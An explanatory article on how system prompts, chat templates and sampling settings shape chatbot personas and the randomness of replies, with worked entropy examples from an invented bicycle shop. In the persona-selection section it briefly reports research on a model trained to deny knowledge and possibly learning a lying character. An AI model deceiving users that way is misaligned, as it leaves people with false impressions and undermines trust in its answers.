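# How system prompts shape chatbot personas and make their replies less random

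## What a system prompt is and how a chatbot picks its words

A system prompt is text that a chatbot's developer places before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight, to tell the underlying language model what role to play and how to answer. It can be a single sentence or many pages. A typical one gives the chatbot a name, sets its tone, lists things to avoid and supplies facts the model would otherwise lack, such as today's date. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, distinguish it from the user's prompts by its scope. A user's request mostly concerns the current exchange, while the system prompt applies to the whole conversation and takes precedence if the two conflict.

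A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. A chatbot writes its replies by drawing words at random according to those probabilities, which is why two people who ask the same question can get different answers. A system prompt is part of the text the model takes in, so it changes which words are likely, but the chatbot still draws them at random.

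### From the user's screen to the model

Take an invented bicycle shop, Fernhill Cycles, with a chat window on its website. The shop has no language model of its own. It rents one from the company that trained it, through an API (application programming interface), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Someone at the shop has written this system prompt:

> You are the assistant for Fernhill Cycles. Be friendly, and use three sentences at most. If you are not sure an item is in stock, say so and ask the customer to phone the shop.

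A customer sends the message "Do you have a child's helmet in blue?" The shop's software collects the system prompt, any earlier messages and the new one, and labels each with a role: system, user or assistant. It then joins them into one text using a chat template, a fixed format that comes with the model. In this case, the text contains the shop's three-sentence system prompt and then the customer's question, with markers showing where each begins and ends. The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from that point, and the chat window shows the continuation as the reply.

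Without the last of these markers, a model may carry on writing the customer's message instead of answering it, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The guide also compares two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were trained from the same original model but use different markers. Such models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

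A template can add text that the developer never wrote, so a model may not start with an empty prompt even when the developer leaves the system prompt field blank. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* shows that the template for SmolLM2, a small model, inserts a sentence naming the model and its maker whenever the developer supplies no system message. The template for Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, adds a current date and the date when the model's training data ends.

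Suppose the customer follows up with "And in red?" The model has kept nothing from the first exchange, so the shop's software resends the system prompt, the question about the blue helmet and the reply, along with the new question. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls this arrangement stateless and adds that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude, Anthropic's model. A developer can make them up, since the model works only from the text it receives.

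Some services now store the conversation for the developer. Anthropic is testing a version in which the developer sends only the new messages, and the stored thread expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI also offers stored conversations, but still bills all the earlier tokens as input each time. Storage saves the developer from resending the old text, but that text still goes into the model. OpenAI's *Text generation* guide says that instructions sent through the dedicated instructions field apply to one request only. A developer who links the next request to a stored reply has to send them again, or the chatbot answers without them.

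### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model choosing the next token after "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model spreads its probabilities over tens of thousands of tokens. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, so "all" is drawn 44% of the time. The software adds the drawn token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the software draws again. This repeats until the software draws the token that marks the end of the turn.

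*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares drawing the next word to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths are the words' probabilities. One alternative, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable word.

Each draw affects all the later ones, because the model computes the next probabilities from the text so far. The same paper calculates how likely a reply is to include a rare, implausible token. If the chance of drawing one is 3% at each step, the chance of drawing at least one in a 500-token reply is 1 − 0.97^500, which is practically 1, and a single one can disrupt everything that follows. Many systems therefore trim the list of tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

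Models that reason before they answer also draw the tokens of their reasoning this way. OpenAI (2025) published the message format for gpt-oss, a pair of open models that put their reasoning in a separate channel. Developers should not show this channel to users, and they normally drop the reasoning from the history after the model gives its final answer.

Temperature is a setting, T, that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. (Some recent models no longer let developers change it.) The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total, so that the results again add up to 1:

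p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the power is 2. Squaring the four probabilities gives 0.194, 0.109, 0.023 and 0.006, which add up to about 0.331. When each is divided by that total, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At T = 2 the power is one half, and taking square roots and dividing by their total brings the four probabilities closer together.

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
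|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.35 | 1.75 | 1.93 |

*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that T = 1 uses the model's learned distribution unchanged. In practice, the software applies T one step earlier, to the model's raw score for each token, with the same result. The method is older than language models of this kind. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) traces it to work from 1985. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that programs that accept this value usually treat it as a special case and take the most probable token, or come close to doing so.

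The last row of the table gives the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is calculated as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ and measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely tokens have 2 bits, and a token that is certain to come next leaves 0. The textbook phrase has 1.75 bits, so its next token is fairly open. Entropy rises with temperature. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gives two limits: entropy approaches 0 as T approaches 0, provided that a single token has the top score, and it approaches log₂ of the vocabulary size as T grows without bound. For a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the upper limit is 16 bits. Low entropy doesn't show that an answer is accurate, since a model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong one.

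According to the same paper, OpenAI's API and vLLM, a common program for running models, typically report token probabilities at T = 1, whatever temperature the developer has chosen for the draw. So when researchers measure a prompt's effect by calculating entropy from those probabilities, the result reflects the model's response to the text it received, before the chosen temperature is applied.

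### Base models, assistants and developers

A base model, which is trained only to predict text, often does not treat "Be friendly" as an instruction. After the question about the blue helmet, it might well produce another customer's question, since questions often appear in lists. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that the base version could respond to a question in many ways far from what the user wanted, and needed careful prompting even to answer.

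Developers close this gap with post-training. They train the model further on example conversations that pair instructions with suitable responses, then reward the kinds of reply that people prefer. The example conversations include the chat template's markers, so the model learns from them whose turn it is. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's abilities seemed to come mainly from the first stage of training, and that the ability to steer it came from post-training.

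The company that trains a model is often not the one that offers it to customers, and either can be the developer who writes the system prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists Snap, which built a chatbot inside Snapchat, and Shopify, which built a shopping assistant, among the first businesses to build on GPT-3.5. Anthropic writes and publishes the system prompts for its own website and mobile apps, but its *System prompts* page states that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, where developers such as the bicycle shop write their own.

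The same model can therefore behave differently in the app and through the API, and people can easily mistake a prompt's effect for a property of the model. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, noticed an instruction in the app's prompt for Claude to respond as if it could not recognise faces, and wondered whether the model might do better with faces through the API.

Prompts that make a language model act as an assistant predate the commercial products. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave base models at Anthropic a prompt of 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written the conversations without much planning, yet the models adopted the assistant's manner and often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the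 conversations showed a refusal. In tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt than without it, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. The separate system role reached commercial interfaces in March 2023, when OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to other companies and replaced plain text input with a sequence of labelled messages. Rickard's *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* reproduces an early example, whose system text begins "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI" and then asks for concise answers. Later that month OpenAI invited developers to use the system message to describe the style and task they wanted. OpenAI has since changed the names in its gpt-oss format, which keeps the system message for the model's identity, dates and technical settings, and puts what most people call the system prompt into a "developer"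 message.

Askell and colleagues also explain how a prompt differs from training. Let P(X) be the probability that a model assigns to a text X. Training on new text changes P(X). A prompt leaves the model unchanged and supplies a context C, so the relevant probability becomes P(X|C), the probability of X given that C comes before it. For example, a model given a list of the numbers from 1 to 63 as context will assign a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model trained on that list is not especially likely to start with 64 when it has no context, though it will pick up the counting pattern if the sequence continues. In the bicycle shop, C is the system prompt together with the conversation so far, and X is the reply. If the shop rewrites one of the prompt's three sentences, the probabilities can shift from the first token of the next reply onward, without retraining or a change in temperature.

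## How added instructions narrow the range of likely replies

For the first reply in a conversation, the context C consists of the system prompt, s, and the user's message, x. Write y for the complete reply. Its probability, p(y | s, x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | s, x) = p(y₁ | s, x) × p(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × p(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂) × …

The system prompt appears in every factor, so it can affect the last word of a reply as well as the first.

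A developer who wants to know whether a prompt works has to look at many replies. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how strongly it expresses a persona, then averages the scores of a model's replies to one question under one system prompt. A chatbot with an average of 0.9 may still answer out of character now and then.

### A worked example

Suppose the chatbot at Fernhill Cycles can answer the question about a child's blue helmet in four styles. The probability of a style is the sum of the probabilities of all replies in that style. The table uses invented figures.

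| Style of reply | No prompt | Shop's prompt | No prompt, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer with buying advice | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| List of helmets | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Bare yes or no | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Short, friendly, suggests phoning if unsure | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.85 | 0.62 | 1.56 |

The prompt cuts the entropy by about two thirds. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely styles that would be just as hard to predict. That number falls from 3.6 without the prompt to 1.5 with it. Even with the prompt, one customer in ten gets a style the shop did not ask for.

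Lowering the temperature to 0.5 also narrows the range, but it makes the reply the shop wants even rarer. For simplicity, the calculation treats each style as a single token, although real software applies temperature token by token. Temperature raises every probability to the same power, so the order of the styles doesn't change. At a temperature of about 0.13, the long answer with buying advice would reach a probability of 0.90. No temperature can do that for the short, friendly reply, whose probability only rises towards 0.25 as the temperature increases. The prompt can make that reply the most likely one because it changes the probabilities to which temperature is applied.

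### Why some prompts widen the range

A standard identity in information theory can look like a guarantee that instructions reduce variety. Keep the customer's message fixed, and suppose that the system prompt S comes from a collection of prompts, each used with a certain frequency. Then

H(Y | S) = H(Y) − I(S; Y)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the replies pooled across all prompts, and H(Y | S) is the entropy of the replies under each prompt, averaged over prompts. The difference, I(S; Y), is the mutual information between prompt and reply, which measures how much knowing the prompt helps predict the reply. It is never negative, so on average, knowing the prompt cannot make replies harder to predict.

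The guarantee holds only on average, so a single prompt can still have a higher entropy than the pooled replies. Suppose two prompts are each used half the time. One is the shop's prompt from the table, with an entropy of 0.62 bits. The other is "Vary the form of your answers", which gives each of the four styles a probability of 0.25, for an entropy of 2 bits. The average entropy is 1.31 bits. Pooling the replies gives probabilities of 0.15, 0.14, 0.135 and 0.575, with an entropy of 1.66 bits. This is 0.35 bits above the average, which is the mutual information, but 0.34 bits below the entropy of the second prompt.

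It also has a higher entropy than the 1.85 bits the chatbot had with no system prompt. The identity allows this because it compares each prompt with the pool of replies, not with an empty system prompt, which is another input with its own distribution.

*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) tested how GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, chose among three ways of handling an emotion in 50 scenarios. With no persona, the model chose deep acting, which means working to feel the appropriate emotion, 68% of the time. When the prompt named a fictional character or listed the character's traits, that share fell to about 37%. Personas seem to have made the model less predictable, but this could be misleading because the figures pool 50 characters. Each character might be quite consistent, with most of the variety coming from the differences between them.

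Varying a prompt makes the replies more varied only if they depend on what changes. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), changing a prompt's meaning from one call to the next raised the entropy of the answers by 0.417 nats (0.60 bits). Changing only details such as spacing and punctuation raised it by 0.003 nats.

More detail in a prompt can also widen the range of replies to it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the branching factor of replies, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, by averaging the entropy over a reply's tokens and taking the exponential. In a task that asked for text on a topic without certain words, banning more words raised the branching factor. In a news-writing task, giving the model more of the article generally lowered it. Across all tasks and models,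 extra detail had no consistent effect.

One suggested explanation is that negative instructions may be hard for the models to process. A simpler one might be that a ban removes some options without specifying which remaining one to use. "Do not give a long answer" leaves the shop's chatbot with three styles, while "Answer in one short, friendly sentence" leaves it with little choice. The experiments varied the task description, so they do not show how a list of bans in a system prompt would work.

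### The prompt as a choice of character

The formula p(y | s, x) does not explain why three sentences from a bicycle shop should change so much about a reply, including things they never mention. One popular account is that the prompt selects a character. Let z stand for a possible speaker. The probability of a reply is then a sum over speakers:

p(y | s, x) = Σ_z p(z | s, x) × p(y | z, s, x)

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use an equation of this kind to describe base models. A base model learns from text written by many people with different moods, beliefs and aims, which the text does not label. Continuing a conversation is then like choosing a speaker who fits the text so far and writing what that speaker would write.

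For simplicity, suppose only two characters fit the helmet question. A shop assistant gives the short, friendly reply 95% of the time, and a regular on a cycling forum gives it 5% of the time. If the shop assistant has a weight of about 0.06, the short reply has a probability of 0.10, as in the table. If the prompt raises that weight to 0.94, the probability becomes 0.90, even though each character is as likely to give the short reply as before.

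*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this account for chatbots built on base models. A hidden prompt describes the chatbot and gives some sample dialogue, and the most plausible continuation is what someone who fits that description would write. The paper adds an idea from a 2022 online essay, which compared the model to a simulator that can run any number of characters but is not itself one of them.

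Unlike an actor who knows the part before going on stage, a chatbot may leave much of its character undecided. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, without having chosen an object. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. The researchers point out that a chatbot could avoid this by writing the object down in text the user does not see. A model that reasons before it answers can write the object in its reasoning, but the note is lost if the developer drops the reasoning from the conversation history.

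The same thing happens with personas. A short list of traits fits many people, so the model can fill in the rest differently in two conversations that start from the same list. Under the shop's prompt, the assistant might tell one customer that it cycles to work and another that it has never learned to ride. Kang and colleagues argue that this is not an error, because the prompt never specified whether the assistant cycles. To keep a new detail fixed, the developer has to include it in the text the model receives from then on. A long life story in the prompt fixes more of these details in advance.

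The fullest statement of the account for commercial assistants is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). The paper proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain what users see.

The account also predicts that a model that shows one trait should show others that usually go with it. Its clearest examples come from training. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also came to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. The account also draws on work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that track traits such as sycophancy. System prompts and training both shift the model along these directions, which suggests that they work partly through the same mechanisms.

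### How well the account holds up

The equation alone proves little, because any probability distribution can be split into a sum over almost anything, including the reader's age or the weather. The account is informative only if the characters are reasonably stable and a prompt works mainly by changing their weights. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally.

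In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much system prompts change the internal activity of 17 post-trained models. A model processes text in a series of layers. They compared each layer's activity on the same questions with and without a system prompt, and counted the layer as changed if the similarity fell below 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed about 50% of the layers on average, compared with 5% for minimal instructions. A prompt to be a Shakespearean actor changed 61%, and one to be a kindergarten teacher changed 36%.

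So a persona prompt does more than swap a few words at the end of the computation. However, prompts that only set a format, without describing anybody, changed 44% of the layers. We would expect deep changes if a prompt selected a character, but they also occur when it only sets a format.

Some behaviour is hard to attribute to any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues interpret this as the model playing the Assistant character badly, by giving it contradictory habits. That may be right, but if any odd behaviour can be explained as bad acting, the account becomes hard to refute.

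Marks and colleagues take another of their results more seriously. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, who promised to flip a coin and assign a probability puzzle for heads or a program for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The model had to continue the user's text rather than reply as the Assistant. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 versions of the test, the base model behind Claude typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If post-training only changed which character answers, the post-trained model should have done the same. They conclude that it is too strong to regard a post-trained model as a base model with better-chosen characters.

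They offer several explanations and do not choose between them. In one, which they compare to an operating system, the model has no aims of its own, and the Assistant's traits have spread to everything it writes. In the opposite explanation, the model itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. In a third, between these two, a simple mechanism switches between characters. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who lies. Or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 when it gets those questions, in which case the user gets a false impression although no character has lied. Applying the equation to the replies alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

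Kang and colleagues think that the simple account fails after post-training. In their view, an instruction-tuned model keeps much the same personality whatever the context, and the context determines only things like its goals. They had base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models continue real conversations in the role of the human user. The base models predicted the human's actual words about as well as their own. The instruction-tuned models predicted their own words very well and the human's much less well, although their prompt told them to act as the user. This is good evidence that instruction-tuned models imitate a varied population badly, but weaker evidence about a model playing a shop assistant, because playing one described character is a different task from covering the range of real people.

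### How far post-training has already narrowed the replies

A post-trained model gives a narrower range of replies than its base model even before a business adds a system prompt. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this with eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They drew 50 replies to each request from a base model and 50 from its post-trained version, at a temperature of 1, and recorded which food, sport or philosopher came up. For all eight requests, the post-trained model named fewer different topics, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the replies.

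The post-trained model seems to settle on its topic before producing the first word. When the researchers started its reply with "Haggis is", the rest was less predictable than when a user asked about haggis. The base model showed the opposite effect, perhaps because its topic was still open and those words narrowed it.

Yang and colleagues provide figures for single tokens. They compared Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models with their post-trained versions, using 50 replies to each prompt, on tasks that ranged from exam questions to stories. Post-training divided the branching factor by between two and five overall. At the start of a reply, it could fall by as much as a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2 (3.6 bits to 0.3). In one openly released series of models, the branching factor for stories fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on example replies, and then to 2.17 after training on preferences.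 In some cases, therefore, post-training leaves little for a system prompt to narrow.

Another experiment tested whether post-training creates these narrow paths or only leads the model onto them. A large Llama 3 base model wrote the replies, and whenever it was unsure of the next word, a small post-trained model supplied one. The branching factor dropped quickly, and most of the supplied words came early in the reply. This suggests that the predictable paths already exist in the base model and that a few words such as "Sure" are enough to reach them. A system prompt also adds text, so it may well lead the model onto some of the same paths. But the experiment does not show that a developer's instructions could do this on their own, because the supplied words came from a post-trained model.

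Some of the narrowing comes from the reply getting longer, rather than from training or the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor tends to fall over the course of a reply, even in base models and when the prompt is a string of random tokens. When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then usually fell again. G. and Lindsey found no such decline in a base model at a temperature of 1, only at lower temperatures. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up a tenth of the probability at each draw, and unexpected words tend to make the next ones less predictable.

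To separate the prompt's share from that of post-training, one can split the total fall in entropy into two steps:

H(base) − H(post-trained, with prompt) = [H(base) − H(post-trained)] + [H(post-trained) − H(post-trained, with prompt)]

The bracket that compares the base model with the post-trained one measures the contribution of post-training, and the other measures the contribution of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that post-training influences the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. They measured detail by, for example, the number of worked examples or the length of a story outline, so their results do not establish how much a persona contributes.

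The two shares are also hard to separate, because much of post-training's effect depends on the context. Yang and colleagues used the chat template for the post-trained models, so their comparison includes any effect of the template. G. and Lindsey report that the median entropy per token was 0.02 nats when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processed its own chat replies, and 1.74 nats when it processed ordinary web text without a template. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued with the technical data of a programming notebook, much as a base model might.

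G. and Lindsey also tested system prompts directly by having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write and then reread text under eight personas. Entropy was lowest when the model did both as the default Assistant. It was slightly higher when the model did both as another persona, so in this model the persona prompts slightly raised entropy instead of lowering it.

G. and Lindsey measured how predictable each token was, while the bicycle shop's table deals with styles of reply, so their result is consistent with the table. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two near-synonyms with equal probability double the branching factor for that step but hardly change the reply. Likewise, a prompt that asks for a pirate can allow more ways to word each sentence while making it almost certain that the reply will sound like a pirate.

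## What a system prompt can control that temperature cannot

Suppose the bicycle shop sends its chatbot the helmet question a thousand times with the same system prompt. The replies will still differ, because the software samples the tokens again each time. Until recently, developers who wanted less of this run-to-run variation usually turned down the temperature. That makes the replies more alike, but it does not let the developer choose their content.

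### What the sampling settings do

Temperature keeps every token on the model's list, while top-k and top-p shorten the list and scale up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. After "So long and thanks for", top-k with k = 2 leaves only "all", at 57%, and "the", at 43%. Top-p with p = 0.9 also keeps "your", because the first two tokens have a combined probability of only 0.77. The two methods differ most when one token is nearly certain. If its probability is 0.95, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only that token, while top-k with k = 50 also keeps 49 unlikely ones.

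None of these settings can move a token up the list. Suppose the shop has sold its last blue helmet, the system prompt doesn't mention this, and the model starts its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, "Yes" rises to 88%. At zero, almost every customer gets the wrong answer. A sentence in the system prompt saying that blue helmets are out of stock could make "No" the more likely word.

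*LLM4Trust* (2026) tested several models on a reasoning task about trust, running it five times at each temperature. Lower temperatures gave more consistent outputs, but temperature had no clear link to accuracy.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined whether a single run shows how Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, handles requests it might refuse. A single run agreed with the verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1. These figures measure only how consistent the model is with itself, so a model that gave dangerous help every time would score 100%.

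### How commercial models lost these settings

When OpenAI released its GPT-5 reasoning models in August 2025, they accepted only the default temperature of 1, though the chat version of GPT-5 still let developers change it. Developers complained in a thread on the company's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. One who worked in healthcare considered limits on variability valuable for controlling clinical risk. Another decided to keep a storytelling app on the older GPT-4.1. Limiting variability does help in healthcare, because repeatable replies are easier to check before patients see them, but a low temperature would make a harmful reply just as repeatable.

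Anthropic made a similar change with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. According to its *migration guide*, a request to that model or a later Opus model returns an error if it sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. But OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, silently ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes a similar rule from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but doesn't use it. A developer could therefore set the temperature to 0, see no error and wrongly conclude that the setting works.

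The restrictions continue in newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove temperature and top-p unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they cannot change the temperature on either model. They can still change it on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off.

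OpenAI does not explain its instruction. Its rule suggests that the restriction is related to reasoning, perhaps because an unusual temperature would also affect the reasoning tokens. That cannot fully explain Anthropic's decision, since Opus 4.7 rejects the settings even when reasoning is off, as it is by default. Anthropic comes closest to giving a reason when it reminds developers that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs". This is true, but a low temperature did make replies more alike.

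Both companies direct developers to the prompt instead. Anthropic calls prompting the recommended way to guide the model's behaviour. OpenAI supplies sample instructions for plain paragraphs and simple language, because GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists and tables and may repeat phrases across sessions. OpenAI had already advised developers using GPT-5.5 that customer-facing products may need explicit guidance on personality, warmth and formatting. Anthropic has also ended prefilling, which let developers write the first words of a reply for the model to continue, and tells them to use system prompt instructions instead.

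Developers who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers keep control of the sampling software. They can set temperature, top-k and top-p, and can fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" draws. With the same probabilities and the same seed, the software draws the same tokens, even at a temperature of 1. *Wrong and More Confident* lists Qwen's instruction-tuned models, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2 chat models among those that still respond to temperature when used through an API.

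Differences between open and commercial models make comparisons harder. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) ran its local models at a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, but could only use the provider's defaults for Claude Opus 5. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, used Gemini 2.5 Flash at a temperature of 0 and GPT-5-mini with no temperature setting. It therefore did not compare how random the two models were.

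### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical replies

Even at a temperature of 0, where there is no random draw, the same request can produce different replies because the probabilities can change slightly between runs.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds a great many numbers to calculate each token's score.

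Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, disputes the common explanation that replies vary at temperature zero because graphics processors add up the results of simultaneous calculations in whatever order they finish. The usual calculations for producing a reply do not depend on which part finishes first. Horace He points out in the paper that a graphics processor gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times.

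He's explanation is batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Other people's traffic can slightly alter the scores behind the bicycle shop's reply. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from different text, and the replies can drift further apart.

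To show the effect, the lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 began "New York City". The lab then replaced the software with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

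The fix made replies slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later reduced the extra time from about 62% to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could force the whole batch onto the slower software, cutting throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why companies used repeatable-output modes mainly for debugging and verification. It proposes checking replies as the model produces them and redoing parts where needed, so that other requests keep their speed.

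The fixes don't always work, either. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM. They varied the batch size and other things a server may change, such as whether it processes a long prompt in one piece or several. Three of the four configurations passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every kind with Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. For example, one vLLM configuration running Gemma matched in 193 of 296 comparisons across batches. Qin and colleagues compared the raw scores down to the last bit, so many of these mismatches may not have changed any words. Their own program matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models, but was slower than the standard modes.

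The slowdown has since shrunk further. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) made replies independent of the batch, with each token taking only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with the standard software. The existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Their method keeps many of the fast calculation routines and holds constant only the few choices that would otherwise depend on the batch.

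Only the people who run the model can install these fixes. A system prompt can include an instruction to give identical answers every time, but it cannot change how the server adds numbers. A fixed seed doesn't solve the problem either, because if the probabilities shift slightly, the same random number can select a different token.

### What the other controls fix

| Control | What it fixes | What can still vary |
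|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions and facts the model receives | Whether the reply follows them, and its wording |
| Output schema | The fields of a reply and the values they allow | The content of those fields |
| Effort setting | Roughly how much the model reasons | The tone, content and length of the reply |
| Pinned model version | The model that computes the probabilities | The random draws and the rounding |
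| Temperature, where available | How strongly the draw favours likely tokens | The replies, even at a setting of zero |
| Fixed seed with fully repeatable software | The exact reply to an exact input | The reply to any other input |

An output schema is a formal description of a reply's structure. The bicycle shop could require one field called "in stock", set to "yes", "no" or "unknown", and another for the message to the customer. Software can enforce the schema by ruling out format-breaking tokens before each draw. This can exclude even the most probable token, which top-k and top-p never do. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends this kind of feature for replies in JSON, a standard format for data that other programs read. But "yes" fits the shop's schema even when the item is out of stock. The system prompt still has to tell the model when to choose "unknown", and the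 model has to follow that instruction.

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's current models offer five levels, but the amount of reasoning at each level varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tends to reason more at a given level than Opus 5 did. Lowering the effort on Opus 5 reduces the reasoning but does not reliably shorten the visible reply, so Anthropic advises developers to ask for a particular length in the prompt. A prompt can be less effective than the effort setting at reducing reasoning. When Anthropic tested a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" on Claude Fable 5.2, the model still reasoned at medium effort and above, so Anthropic advises developers to remove such lines and lower the effort.

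A new model can respond differently to an old prompt, so developers often pin the version they have tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists snapshots for this purpose. But pinning does not make a single test reliable. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8, but the advantage disappeared in a second round of tests that started about a day later. Opus 5's score fell by more than the spread of its three earlier runs. The paper leaves open whether the model behind the name had changed or those runs had understated its normal variation. Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as a fixed model ID, which makes a change of model less likely, though the software that runs it could still have changed.

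### How much replies vary under one prompt

How much a model's replies vary between runs depends heavily on what counts as a difference. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated the same prompts at a temperature of 0. About 24% of outputs were distinct for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the words stayed the same, with an average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.89 for GPT-4o mini and 0.97 for Llama. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new reply.

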